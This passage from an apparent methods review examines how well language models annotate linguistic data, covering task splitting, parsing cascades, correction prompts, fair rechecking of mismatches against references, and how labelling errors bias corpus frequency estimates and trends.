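
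| Method | Prompts per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 14 relations | 1 | 36.84% |
| Ask "is it this relation?" for each of the 14, then choose among those with a "yes" | up to 15 | 30.69% |
| Ask a factual question for each relation, such as which event came first, then choose | up to 15 | 36.98% |
| Supply a linking phrase, then choose from a short list based on it | 2 | 15.52% |

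Out of 1,463 items, the best split method got two more right than the single question, and it needed up to 15 times as many prompts. Each of its 14 questions also came with two solved examples, an advantage the single question lacked. A supervised model scored about 68%.

Splitting by label probably failed here because usually only one relation counts as correct, but the model can answer "yes" to several. It then still has to choose among them, as in the original task, but from a shorter list.

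A sentence can contain a person, a company and a city, so finding one type of name doesn't rule out the others. In *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on finding names and similar expressions and labelling their type. They asked for all types at once, or for one type at a time with the earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation. Asking for one type at a time raised F1 on all seven datasets, by an average of 9.2 points on two sets of technical reports from nuclear power plants and 3.8 points on five general datasets.

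That is good evidence that splitting helped GPT-3.5, but the model was still a poor annotator. Its F1 after splitting ranged from 22% to 49%, compared with 69% to 97% for supervised systems. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model may handle all the types in one pass.

Yung and colleagues also mention a 2023 study in which a tree of yes-or-no questions made ChatGPT much better at choosing which of 32 functions an utterance serves in a dialogue. Each answer rules out a whole branch, which leaves fewer labels to choose between. But the study covered only 189 utterances, and the tree took a lot of work to design.

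### Passing labels to the next prompt

Adel and colleagues ran the best recent test of a cascade, using Arabic newspaper sentences. Four models each parsed the raw text directly, then parsed the same sentences with their own earlier predictions of each word's 14 grammatical features. Each model did both versions without solved examples and with ten.

The table lists the results in order of how often the model had predicted the right word class.

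| Model and prompt | Word class right | All 14 features right | LAS, direct | LAS, cascade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, no examples | 71.2% | 7.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3, no examples | 81.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% | 23.7% | −4.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ten examples | 82.7% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 58.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 91.1% | 39.7% | 52.3% | 57.4% | +5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no examples | 92.5% | 48.8% | 72.1% | 72.7% | +0.6 |
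| Qwen3, ten examples | 95.0% | 76.5% | 67.8% | 68.1% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 96.7% | 86.2% | 78.4% | 80.7% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ten examples | 96.9% | 86.6% | 85.2% | 85.8% | +0.6 |

Without examples, the results fit the simple model. The cascade helped the two language models with the more accurate first step and hurt the other two. With examples, the fit depends on how first-step accuracy is measured. Llama got all 14 features right more often with examples (57%) than GPT-5.2 did without them (40%), yet the cascade hurt Llama and helped GPT-5.2. Their average accuracy per feature was almost identical, at 90.1% for Llama and 89.9% for GPT-5.2.

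The cascade's effect tracks word-class accuracy more closely. The cascade lowered LAS in all three results where the word class was right less than 83% of the time, and raised it in all five where it was right more than 91% of the time. This makes sense, because a parser needs to know which word is the verb more than it needs a noun's gender. But the pattern was picked out afterwards from eight results, and accuracy on grammatical case separates the gains from the losses equally well. Models that tag well also tend to be better at everything else, including parsing correctly when given wrong tags.

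The prompt warned the models that the predictions might contain errors and that the original text took priority. A model that follows this warning can recover from a wrong prediction, which raises p0 and makes the cascade safer. Qwen3 still lost four points, so the warning doesn't reliably prevent such losses.

The gain is also hard to interpret because the cascade prompt contained definitions of all 14 features as well as the predictions, and the definitions might help by themselves. With the cascade, GPT-5.2 without examples also divided words into their grammatical pieces more accurately (F1 rose from 90.1% to 93.1%), so some of the 5.1 points probably came from this improvement rather than from better grammatical analysis. Adel and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, and changes of half a point could easily disappear in a second run.

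In Yung and colleagues' method with the linking phrase, the first answer determined the list of choices for the second, so an unsuitable phrase could remove the right relation from the list. The second step then couldn't correct the error, which puts p0 close to zero. The method scored 15.5%, while always answering "cause" would have scored at least 26%. Yung and colleagues took the method from a project where it worked well for untrained human annotators, so a procedure that makes a task easier for people can make it harder for a model.

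Xie and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to changing only the quality of the first step. When they began the prompt by telling GPT-3.5 to work out the sentence's dependency structure before looking for names, F1 fell on all seven datasets, by up to three points. When a conventional parser supplied the structure instead, F1 rose on six of the seven, by up to three points, so the structure was useful when the model didn't have to produce it.

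Another way to improve the first step is to discard its doubtful results. Tian, Xia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Are No Longer Shallow Parsers* for constituency parsing, which groups words into nested phrases instead of linking each word to a head. They asked the model for simple phrases, filtered out the low-quality ones, and put the rest in the prompt for the full parse. They report better parses in English and Chinese. In the formula, filtering raises *a* but gives the second step fewer phrases to use.

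### Having the model write the rules first

Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with Symbolic Rules*, split parsing into writing grammar rules and applying them, as a linguist might with an unfamiliar language. They tested GPT-4o on eight languages with little annotated text, including Bambara, Yoruba and K'iche'. For each test sentence, the model received five similar parsed sentences and used these to sort words into classes and write rules such as "a verb can have a noun as its subject". The researchers then gave it the rules in a second prompt and asked for the parse.

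The rules clearly helped when the parsing prompt had no solved examples. With three examples they helped less, and with five they no longer helped. This isn't surprising, because the model had derived the rules from five examples. A prompt with rules and no examples is only nominally zero-shot, since someone had to parse the sentences the rules came from.

The rules' one practical advantage is that they take up much less space than the examples. But Ginn and Palmer found a method that needed less computation and worked at least as well. A program listed the heads and relations that each word had in the training data, without any generalisation by the model. Their estimated confidence that this list improved on a plain list of relation names was 98% without examples, but only 44% with five. Official annotation guidelines written by people helped less than either method.

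In one Bambara sentence, the main verb was *ye*, but the five examples used *ye* only as an auxiliary. In the first step, the model put *ye* in a separate class of auxiliaries, which led it to choose an unrelated noun as the root in the second step. In another Bambara sentence, the rules were correct but allowed two parses, and the model chose the wrong one. Adding word order to the rules raised average LAS only from 56.0% to 56.3%.

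### Steps within a single answer

When a model writes all the steps in one answer, it can use its earlier steps without a second prompt. This plausibly helps with parsing, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. If it gives the tag, head and relation of each word before going on to the next, it has to choose a head for *the* before it has written anything about *man*. Tagging the whole sentence first lets it use every tag when it chooses heads.

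Matsuda and colleagues tested this on the English Web Treebank with GPT-4o-mini.

| Steps in the answer | Words recovered | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, heads and relations together | 98.5% | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Tags, then heads and relations | 99.1% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Tags, then heads, then relations | 99.6% | 95.1% | 93.5% |

Going from one step to three raised LAS by 2.1 points to 93.5%, removing about a quarter of the errors. Part of this gain, possibly between half a point and one point, came from the model leaving fewer words out of its answer, since missing words lower the score. Most of the benefit came from tagging first. Predicting heads and relations in separate steps added only 0.4 points, and the paper's main results give 93.3% for what appears to be the same three-step setup, so this extra step may make little difference.

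These scores are far above any obtained with instructions alone, because Matsuda and colleagues had trained the model on the treebank's training sentences. Each version had learned its own sequence of steps from thousands of examples. The experiment is good evidence that the order of steps matters for a trained model, but it doesn't show whether a model without that training would benefit from being told to follow the same order.

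Adding steps also uses more of the model's input and output limit. Arabic takes up more of this limit per word, and some long Arabic sentences reached it before the parse was complete. Matsuda and colleagues first tried having the model divide the text into words itself, but they dropped this step because the model did it much less accurately than standard software in Japanese.

Afridi and colleagues tested models without such training, comparing the plain zero-shot prompt with one that let the model reason in ordinary prose before giving its parse. LAS rose by 5.3 points for gpt-oss (95% interval 4.4 to 6.2) and fell by 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B (0.2 to 2.2).

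The reasoning prompt also contained one solved example, which the zero-shot prompt did not, so neither figure measures the effect of reasoning alone. Compared with the prompt that had three fixed examples and no reasoning, the reasoning prompt did 2.7 points better with gpt-oss and 3.6 points worse with Qwen. This comparison is rough because the examples differed, but it suggests that the single example can't explain the opposite results.

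The settings may explain part of the contrast between the two models. Gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but Afridi and colleagues had turned this off, so the reasoning prompt may simply have restored some of that reasoning. Qwen2.5 has no built-in reasoning.

Much of Qwen's 1.2-point loss came from unfinished answers rather than errors in grammatical analysis. Three answers reached the length limit before the parse was finished, so those sentences, which contain 197 of the test's 21,998 words, scored zero. Without reasoning, Qwen got 58% of the words right on the longest sentences. At that accuracy, it would have got about 114 of the 197 words right, which would have added 0.5 points, so a higher limit might have removed nearly half the loss.

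Ginn and Palmer also added step-by-step reasoning to prompts that already had five examples, which lowered accuracy. Together, these results give no general reason to expect reasoning first to improve a parse. It is worth trying on a particular model, but the result may not carry over to another.

### Asking for a second look

Some researchers ask the model to check a finished parse instead of splitting the task beforehand. Afridi and colleagues gave each model the parse from its reasoning prompt, without the reasoning, and asked for corrections. Both models changed about one word in ten.

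| Effect of the correction step | gpt-oss | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong analysis became right | 703 | 756 |
| Right analysis became wrong | 606 | 338 |
| Wrong analysis became wrong in another way | 951 | 990 |
| Change in LAS | +0.4 points | +1.9 points |

For gpt-oss, the correction step introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed, and the interval for the change in LAS (−0.02 to 0.91) just includes zero. Qwen did improve, but the gain mostly made up for what the reasoning prompt had lost. After two prompts and one solved example, Qwen scored only 0.7 points above its plain zero-shot result, a difference that could be due to chance.

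Correction worked much better in Coppola's experiment, where GPT-4 repeatedly criticised and modified the parses of 100 sentences and LAS rose from 76.3% to 84.9%. Coppola checked the changes by hand and judged 89% of them correct. In the tests by Afridi and colleagues, only about a third of the changed words ended up matching the treebank. The two studies used different models, sentences and starting parses, and a person reviewing a change may accept an analysis that a treebank's conventions rule out. But lenient grading alone can't explain the 8.6-point rise in LAS, which is scored against a reference. Repeated correction may work better than a single check, or Coppola's starting parses may have contained errors that were easy to spot.

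In another of Coppola's experiments, GPT-4 judged parses of the 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase, and it did much better when the prompt identified that phrase. When asked only whether the parse was right, GPT-4 was correct 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With the ambiguous phrase identified, it was correct 95% of the time and nearly always gave a sound explanation. Even with only 20 sentences, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

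Coppola treats this as support for dividing the work between a grammar and a language model. But the improvement depended on someone having already found the one point in each sentence where the parse might be wrong, and a linguist with an unannotated corpus doesn't have that information. Coppola answers that the grammar can supply it, since a grammar that produces several parses of a sentence also shows where they differ. This is reasonable, but the grammar produced exactly one parse for each of its 33 test sentences, so there were no differences to show.

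For some constructions, a search rule like Blackmore and Stone's could find the places worth asking about, although it would miss any ambiguity it wasn't designed to find.

*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers*, by Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025), describes a broader method that automatically detects likely errors in a model's parse, searches for relevant grammar rules, and gives the model hints and examples for correcting the errors. It improved parsing on three datasets in English and Chinese. The hints and examples again come from outside the model, so these results don't show that a model can correct its own parses without help.

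### Splitting to save work

Splitting a task may make the labels cheaper even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, Gandhi and Strubell (2026) argue that annotation projects should give each part of a task to whoever can do it adequately at the lowest cost. For example, an expert might do the part that needs judgement and leave the rest to a model.

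The main example is finding names in specialised texts. An annotator normally has to notice a name, decide where it begins and ends, and choose its type. A text of 100 words contains 5,050 stretches of one or more consecutive words, and each could in principle be a name of some type or not a name. If the annotator only marks a position and a type, there are far fewer possibilities. A second step can then find the boundaries by looking at a few words around each mark.

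In Gandhi and Strubell's earlier work, a model needed only 100 to 200 example sentences to learn this second step, so the experts could spend their time finding and classifying the names. In another timing experiment, annotators marked the expressions that refer to people and things almost twice as fast when they didn't also have to link those with the same referent. A model could then do some of the linking.

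Gandhi and Strubell also give a formula for the effort a task takes, which they call its inferential load. It is a weighted sum of the number of possible answers, the amount of text to read, the number of categories to keep in mind and the number of new people or things to identify. Splitting a task usually reduces the number of possible answers, but it can increase the reading because each subtask needs some of the same context. Whether the total falls depends on the weights, which differ between annotators and which Gandhi and Strubell don't estimate. The formula is therefore more useful for thinking about a project than for predicting how much effort it will take.

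An annotation task can be split too far. If a text has 20 names and the scheme has ten types, asking a separate yes-or-no question about every name and type takes 200 questions, when 20 would be enough if each asked for the type of one name. Gandhi and Strubell didn't test this case, but the discourse experiment by Yung and colleagues comes close. It used up to 15 prompts per item and found no real gain.

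These savings are mainly in producing the labels. Gandhi and Strubell leave open whether splitting also reduces the work of checking them. It could increase that work, because each step of a three-step cascade can introduce errors. But a linguist who keeps the output of each step can see where an error began.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Most of these experiments changed something else when they split the task. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of splitting should use the same model, settings and sentences. Coppola's two tagging scores probably come from different models and certainly come from different sentences. Settings can also affect scores, as the reasoning switch in gpt-oss shows.

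Both methods should also have the same information, so the single prompt should include any solved examples, definitions or list of permitted labels that the split prompts include. This would change how we interpret several results. Afridi and colleagues would need to add their worked example to the prompt without reasoning, and Adel and colleagues would need to add the definitions of the 14 features to the direct parsing prompt. Rules derived from five examples should be compared with a prompt that contains those five examples, and Ginn and Palmer found no benefit in that comparison.

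Splitting a task usually means more prompts or longer answers, and some methods improve results only because the model does more computation. Researchers can check for this by running the unsplit prompt several times and taking the most common answer. Xie and colleagues did this with five runs on four of their datasets, and F1 never rose by more than one point. Asking for one type of name at a time had raised F1 by 3.6 to 9.7 points on the same datasets, so extra computation alone doesn't explain their gain.

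Researchers should prepare the single prompt and the split prompts with equal care. If they revise the split prompts ten times and write the single prompt once, the comparison favours splitting. They should also score unfinished answers and missing words the same way for both methods, and report them separately so that readers can distinguish formatting failures from errors in analysis.

A cascade experiment benefits from a third condition in which the reference labels replace the first step's output. If accuracy rises a lot in this condition, a better tagger or some hand correction of the tags would help, but if it hardly rises, the first step isn't worth improving.

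The test also has to be large enough to detect the effect. Afridi and colleagues used 2,077 sentences and could measure the effect of their reasoning prompt on gpt-oss to within about 0.9 points. With 200 similar sentences, the margin of error would be nearly three points, which is larger than most of the gains and losses in the Arabic cascade.

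## Rechecking the cases where model and reference disagree

Some of the mismatches counted as errors so far come from mistakes in the reference, differences of convention or ambiguous text, so raw accuracy can understate how well a model annotates. Coppola used this argument to defend models' tagging but didn't count such cases. Researchers who did count them found many, along with some errors that can't be justified under any convention.

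### Faults in the reference

In the classic study *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, Manning (2011) classified 100 errors by the Stanford tagger, a supervised program that matched about 97.3% of the tags in the Penn Treebank's newspaper text.

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference tag is clearly wrong | 15.5% |
| Annotators had no clear rule and were inconsistent | 28.0% |
| The right tag is unclear in context | 12.0% |
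| The right tag depends on wider context or meaning | 19.5% |
| The tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16.0% |
| The word, or this use of it, was missing from the training data | 9.0% |

The first three rows add up to 55.5%. In phrases such as *the '30s*, the annotators had tagged the decade as a number about half the time and as a plural noun the other half, so no tagger could match them reliably. If the same share of a language model's mismatches were excusable, a model with a raw score of 90% would be right about 95.5% of the time. The share could be higher for a model working from instructions, because it has never been trained to follow the annotators' habits.

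A recent comparison in Latin gives a similar proportion. *THIVLVC* (2026) presents a parser that retrieves annotated examples. Two annotators compared its analyses with the treebank's in 300 cases. They agreed on 173, including 89 where they preferred the parser's analysis and 78 where they preferred the treebank's, which is compatible with an even split. They disagreed on the other 127, so many of these cases have no obvious right answer.

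*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets were wrong, and that models might perform up to 15% better than reported. When a model was more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the reference, the human label was wrong over two thirds of the time.

Tichý and colleagues checked the mismatches in their benchmark and found several kinds of fault in the reference labels. Of the 318 labels for *-ing* clauses, two were wrong and 15 were arguably ambiguous. In the Old English lemma task, the reference listed three instances of *fet* ("feet") under the word for "vessel". Some reference labels gave two alternatives, such as *heofon/heofone*, which no single answer could match. The film reviews have a more basic problem, because their labels come from the reviewer's overall rating rather than a judgement of each sentence. "Light,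 cute and forgettable" therefore counts as positive, although two models reasonably called it negative.

When the best models labelled Old English nouns as singular or plural, most of their disagreements with the reference involved one phrase, *to handa*, which contains *hand* and expresses possession. The models' explanations gave dative singular as a more probable reading of the form than accusative plural. Tichý and colleagues consider this reading philologically sound, and accepting it would raise the best score from about 98% to over 99%.

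Differences in convention also explain much of the remaining gap in Arabic tagging. Adel and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, given ten solved examples, scored 3.4 points below CAMeL Tools, the supervised program, on gender and 3.9 points below it on number. The reference records a word's form, while Gemini often gave its function. For example, the Arabic word for "students" is feminine singular in form but behaves as a masculine plural.

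Gemini was 3.1 points behind CAMeL Tools on grammatical case, and most of the difference came from words whose case the reference marks as "undefined". The reference uses this label for many proper names and for other words with no visible case ending. Gemini got 72.6% of these right and CAMeL Tools 94.4%. The two were almost equal on all other words, at over 98%. A model that inferred the case of an "undefined" word from its role in the sentence would be marked wrong, though many grammarians would accept the analysis.

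### Errors that no convention excuses

The prompt for Gemini labelled the two features "form gender" and "form number", and its ten examples showed how the scheme uses them. Gemini's answers may be good grammar, but they didn't follow the instructions. Tichý and colleagues found the same problem in the spelling task. They told the model to leave proper names alone, but even the best model changed *Iuppyter* to *Jupiter*, which would ruin the data for anyone studying how early printers spelled names.

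On the preposition task, the best model disagreed with the annotator on about 82 of 1,284 prepositions. In many of these cases, the model kept a phrase that some speakers accept, such as "buy something in McDonald's", and some of the annotator's corrections were only stylistic. But the model also left clear errors uncorrected, such as "go in a pub" and "spend so much time in reading a novel".

Adel and colleagues also checked how well the two systems divided raw Arabic text into grammatical pieces, again giving Gemini ten solved examples. They went through 500 sentences by hand and classified every difference from the reference.

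| Difference from the reference | Gemini 3 Flash | CAMeL Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation or spelling variant | 45 | 260 |
| Fault in the reference | 13 | 8 |
| Fault in the input text | 23 | 35 |
| Word divided too little or too much | 15 | 66 |
| Wrong piece substituted | 4 | 3 |
| Piece that isn't in the text at all | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 228 | 372 |

Faults in the reference explain only 6% of Gemini's errors, while 56% are inventions. Gemini inserted English words such as *village* and *standard*, and even Chinese characters. It has fewer errors in total than CAMeL Tools, but the first three rows mostly count errors that are harmless or not the system's fault. Without those rows, Gemini has 147 errors and CAMeL Tools has 69. Excusing errors of convention therefore helps CAMeL Tools, the supervised program, more than it helps Gemini. Anyone who rechecks a language model's errors should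 also recheck those of the system it is compared with.

### Why rechecking only the mismatches inflates the score

If a linguist reviews only the mismatches and gives the model credit wherever its label is defensible, the score can rise or stay the same, but it can't fall. When the model and the reference make the same mistake, their labels match, so the linguist doesn't review them and the mistake still counts as a correct answer.

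Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration warns against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In the guidance's example, a new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test of the other nine patients agrees with the new test on eight. Counting those eight as agreements raises the total to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

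The example then gives the definitive result for all 220 patients. The two tests had agreed on the wrong answer for seven of them, so the new test was right for only 212, or 96.4%. Rechecking the disagreements had made a test with eight errors appear to have one. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve the apparent score.

The same arithmetic applies to annotation. Let *m* be the share of labels that match the reference, *s* the share of those matches that are wrong, and *r* the share of mismatches in which the model is right. Then

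true accuracy = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)r

Checking only the mismatches means assuming that *s*, the share of matches where the model and the reference are both wrong, is zero. If *m* is the raw score and *r* is the share of mismatches where the model is right, the true accuracy is higher than the raw score only if (1 − *m*)*r* is greater than *ms*. For a model with a raw score of 90% that is right in 40% of the mismatches, the two are equal when *s* is 4.4%. For a model with a raw score of 98% that is right in half the mismatches, they are equal when *s* is about 1%. So for a given *r*, the higher the raw score, the fewer shared mistakes it takes to cancel out the gain from rechecking.

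The model and the reference are likely to share mistakes when people made the reference by correcting a program's output, as they did for the Penn Treebank tags. Manning suspected that some of the treebank's confusions between past tenses and participles were the original program's errors that the annotators had missed. A language model could easily make the same mistakes, because different programs often get the same words wrong.

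Manning also did something close to an unbiased recheck. He wrote a couple of hundred rules that used the treebank's sentence structures to correct its tags, and applied them to the whole test portion, whether or not the tagger had matched the old tags. This raised the tagger's accuracy on the development set only from 97.28% to 97.38%. The rules missed some errors, but the gain is still far smaller than the 100 classified errors would suggest. The tagger had learned some of the reference's recurring errors from its training data, so correcting the tags removed some matches as well as adding others. A zero-shot model might gain more, unless its training data included the treebank.

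The *-ing* clauses show how uncertain a correction can be. Tichý and colleagues found 17 wrong or ambiguous reference labels, but the best run had only six mismatches, so it must have matched at least 11 of those labels. If it labeled the two clauses with wrong reference labels correctly, its accuracy rises from 98.1% to 98.7%. If it matched both wrong labels, its accuracy falls to 97.5%. Tichý and colleagues describe their inspection as a look at where the errors arise, not a systematic error analysis.

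### How to recheck fairly

The remedy is to recheck some of the matches too. The simplest way is to recheck a random sample of all the items. If mismatches are rare, it is more efficient to recheck every mismatch and a random sample of the matches, and weight the results from each group by its share of all the items.

In an invented test of 1,000 words, the model matches the reference on 900. An adjudicator reviews all 100 mismatches and finds the model right in 40, the reference right in 50 and neither right in 10. Adding those 40 to the 900 matches would give an accuracy of 94%. But the adjudicator also reviews 200 of the matches and finds six (3%) wrong. That implies about 27 shared mistakes among the 900, so the estimated accuracy is (873 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 91.3%.

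Six errors in 200 matches are too few to estimate the rate of shared mistakes precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, which puts the model's accuracy between roughly 88% and 93%. The recheck therefore doesn't show whether the original 90% was too low or too high. Settling that would take a larger sample of matches, but checking them is tedious and rarely turns up an error.

The adjudicator also shouldn't know which label came from the model. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests whether models can verify claims in peer reviews, two models labelled 800 claims. Where they differed, an adjudicator saw both labels in random order, without the models' names. The adjudicator could also reject both labels, and did so in about one case in ten. Having to choose one would have credited a model with a correct answer in those cases. Because the adjudicator reviewed only the disagreements,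 any mistakes the models shared went uncorrected.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a much weaker procedure. Its two adjudicators, both authors of the paper, saw the original label and both models' reasons for their answers. If they couldn't agree, a majority vote decided, with one vote each for the adjudicators, the original label and the two models being tested. When the adjudicators split between the original label and a label both models chose, the models' label always wins three to two.

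A model's explanation can sway the adjudicator even when the names are hidden, because language models write persuasively whether they are right or wrong. The argument about *to handa* may well be correct, but Tichý and colleagues accepted it after reading the models' case for it. A specialist who hadn't read that case would have been a better judge.

Matches are harder to blind, because both sources give the same label and the adjudicator may simply approve it. In an early Penn Treebank experiment that Manning describes, two people disagreed on 7.2% of the words when they tagged text from scratch and on 4.1% when they corrected a program's tags, presumably in part because both had accepted the program's choices. It is therefore safer for adjudicators to label each item before they see any candidate label. They will make slips of their own, so a second adjudicator is useful.

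Reviewing mismatches first is still a sensible way to repair a corpus, when the aim is to find as many errors as possible in limited time. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), which presents a large collection of parsed Tagalog sentences, trained a parser on its own annotations and reviewed the places where the parser disagreed with them, along with randomly chosen sentences. But a reference repaired by reviewing mismatches keeps the mistakes it shares with the program that guided the repair, which would give that program an unfair advantage in a later comparison.

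### Items with more than one right answer

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that items often lack the single correct label that adjudication assumes. People may agree on whether *learn* is a verb, but they can reasonably differ on the sense of a word or on what an indirect answer means. Plank calls such differences human label variation and distinguishes them from errors, such as slips of attention. A majority vote hides this variation. One study that Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

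Disagreement among linguists limits the score even a perfect annotator can get. Suppose linguists are unanimous on 80% of the instances of *like* and split six to four on the rest. A model that always gives the majority label will match a randomly chosen linguist on 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92% of instances. A model that scored 97% against one linguist's labels would probably be reproducing that linguist's habits.

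Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels separately and comparing the model's answers with the full distribution of human labels. If annotators split six to four on an item, a model that assigned 60% probability to the majority label and 40% to the other would get full credit. Plank acknowledges that telling errors from legitimate variation remains difficult.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors caused by the model from those caused by the ambiguity of the task. They used four education datasets with ordered categories. The one closest to linguistics contains sentences by second-language learners, rated for grammar on a four-level scale. They count a mistake of one level as a boundary error and a larger one as a conceptual error.

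They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 label 150 items from each dataset. Two graduate students then labelled a small sample with the same instructions, and the main results use only 20 items per task. For each type of error, if people make it at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, the method calculates

errors due to the task = m × h ÷ (h + m)

and attributes the rest to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the improvement was in errors attributed to the model. The share attributed to the task differed by less than one percentage point, and changing the prompt hardly affected it either. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts can't remove the ambiguity in a task.

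The conclusion is plausible, but the formula produces much of this stability by itself. If people err on 10% of items and a model improves from 30% errors to 20%, the errors it attributes to the task fall only from 7.5% to 6.7% of items, whatever the real causes were. The formula also compares only overall error rates, so it doesn't show whether the people and the model struggled with the same items. If both err on 20% of items, it attributes half of the model's errors to the task, even if they never err on the same item. It also relies on a trustworthy reference, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

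The distinction between small and large errors is more useful. Two models could both score 80% on the grammar ratings, even if one usually missed by a single level and the other confused the best sentences with the worst. But most linguistic categories have no order, so the distinction doesn't apply to labels such as noun and verb. For these, it is more informative to have several people label the same items independently and check whether the model's errors fall on the items where people disagree.

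A model's labels can be unreliable even when human annotators also disagree. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, reports that a model did better than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was too low for either the human or the model labels to be reliable training data for other programs. A linguist who finds agreement this low may need clearer categories before choosing an annotator.

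### When the convention matters anyway

A defensible label can still be wrong for a particular project. Suppose a linguist is extending an existing Arabic corpus that records gender by form. If a model labels the new texts by function, a search for feminine nouns will find the word for "students" in the old half of the corpus but not in the new half. This linguist needs the raw score against the existing scheme, because counting good alternative analyses as correct would hide the inconsistency.

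Manning's experiments show how a tagger can score lower for producing better labels when they differ from the reference. The tagger's accuracy on the old development labels fell from 97.28% to 97.21% when he corrected only the training data, but rose to 97.75% when he corrected the development labels too.

Some words don't fit naturally under any tag, so annotators can at best tag them consistently. In the Penn Treebank, annotators tagged *worth* as an adjective 65 times, a noun 39 times and a preposition 10 times. Many of the noun tags are right, as in "net worth", but in "worth ten dollars" the word behaves partly like an adjective and partly like a preposition. Manning suggests choosing a tag for such uses by convention and admitting that it is only a convention.

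Inconsistent labels also create work later. *UD-English-CHILDES* (2025) combines three treebanks of conversations with children. All three already used Universal Dependencies, but three trained graduate students still had to correct errors and make the annotations consistent. Many errors were mismatches between word classes and relations, which arose because two of the treebanks used automatic tags.

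A consistent difference in convention is easier to repair than scattered mistakes. If a model always labels a certain group of nouns by function, a short program with a word list can convert the labels, much as Manning's rules corrected hundreds of tags at a time. But if the model has modernised the spelling of a name, the linguist needs the source text to restore the original.

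## What annotation errors do to the findings of a corpus study

Linguists usually annotate a corpus to count something, such as how often a construction occurs or whether it has become more common. Wrong labels distort those counts by an amount that depends on which kinds of error the model makes and where in the corpus it makes them. A single accuracy score doesn't measure either.

### A rare construction

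Suppose a search returns 10,000 lines, and 2% of them contain the construction a linguist wants to study. A model labels 97% of the true cases and 97% of the other lines correctly, so its accuracy is 97%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Construction** | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| **Something else** | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 488 | 9,512 | 10,000 |

The model flags 488 lines, but only 194 of them (40%) contain the construction. The linguist would estimate its frequency at 4.9%, more than twice the true figure. A program that flagged nothing at all would be 98% accurate.

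Recall, the share of true cases found, is also called sensitivity. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model correctly rejects. When a construction is rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity because there are many more non-cases to get wrong. Raising specificity to 99% in this example would bring the estimate down to 2.9%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would make the estimate slightly worse, since the six missed cases offset some of the false positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern for rare posts that break an online platform's rules.

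False positives also make real changes look smaller. If the construction doubled from 2% to 4%, the model's labels would show a rise from 4.9% to 6.8%, an increase of only about 40%.

### Errors that create a trend

Now take a construction that makes up 20% of the lines in two periods, so nothing has changed. The model finds 95% of the true cases in both periods. It correctly rejects 98% of the non-cases in the first period but only 93% in the second, perhaps because a similar-looking construction has become common. The observed rates are then

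- first period: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6%
- second period: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.07 = 24.6%

The construction seems to have become about a fifth more common. With 5,000 lines from each period, a standard significance test would give a p-value of about two in a million. More data would only make the false trend look more certain. Accuracy over both periods is 95.4%, which many researchers would accept.

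Error rates that are the same in both periods can't do this. They only shrink a difference, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug safety, shows:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If sensitivity were 95% and specificity 93% in both periods, a true rise of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.8. A linguist who finds a trend therefore needs to know whether the error rates were the same in the two periods, even if they were low in both.

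There is evidence from linguistics that the choice of annotation program can affect the trends a study finds. In *Syntactic Language Change in English and German*, Chen, Breitbarth and colleagues (2024) ran five supervised parsers on about 160 years of parliamentary debates and calculated 15 measures of sentence structure. They found evidence that old spellings and scanning errors did not greatly affect the newer parsers. The trends still depended on the parser, and the researchers advise against relying on just one. The parsers were not language models, but the same risk applies to any automatic annotator.

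### Correcting the count

If the linguist knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models. In the first example, it gives (0.0488 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0188 ÷ 0.94, or 2%.

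In the second example, the correction also works if the linguist uses each period's own specificity. But if the linguist checks lines from both periods together and uses the average specificity of 95.5%, the corrected rates are 17.8% and 22.2%, and the false trend grows from 4.0 to 4.4 points.

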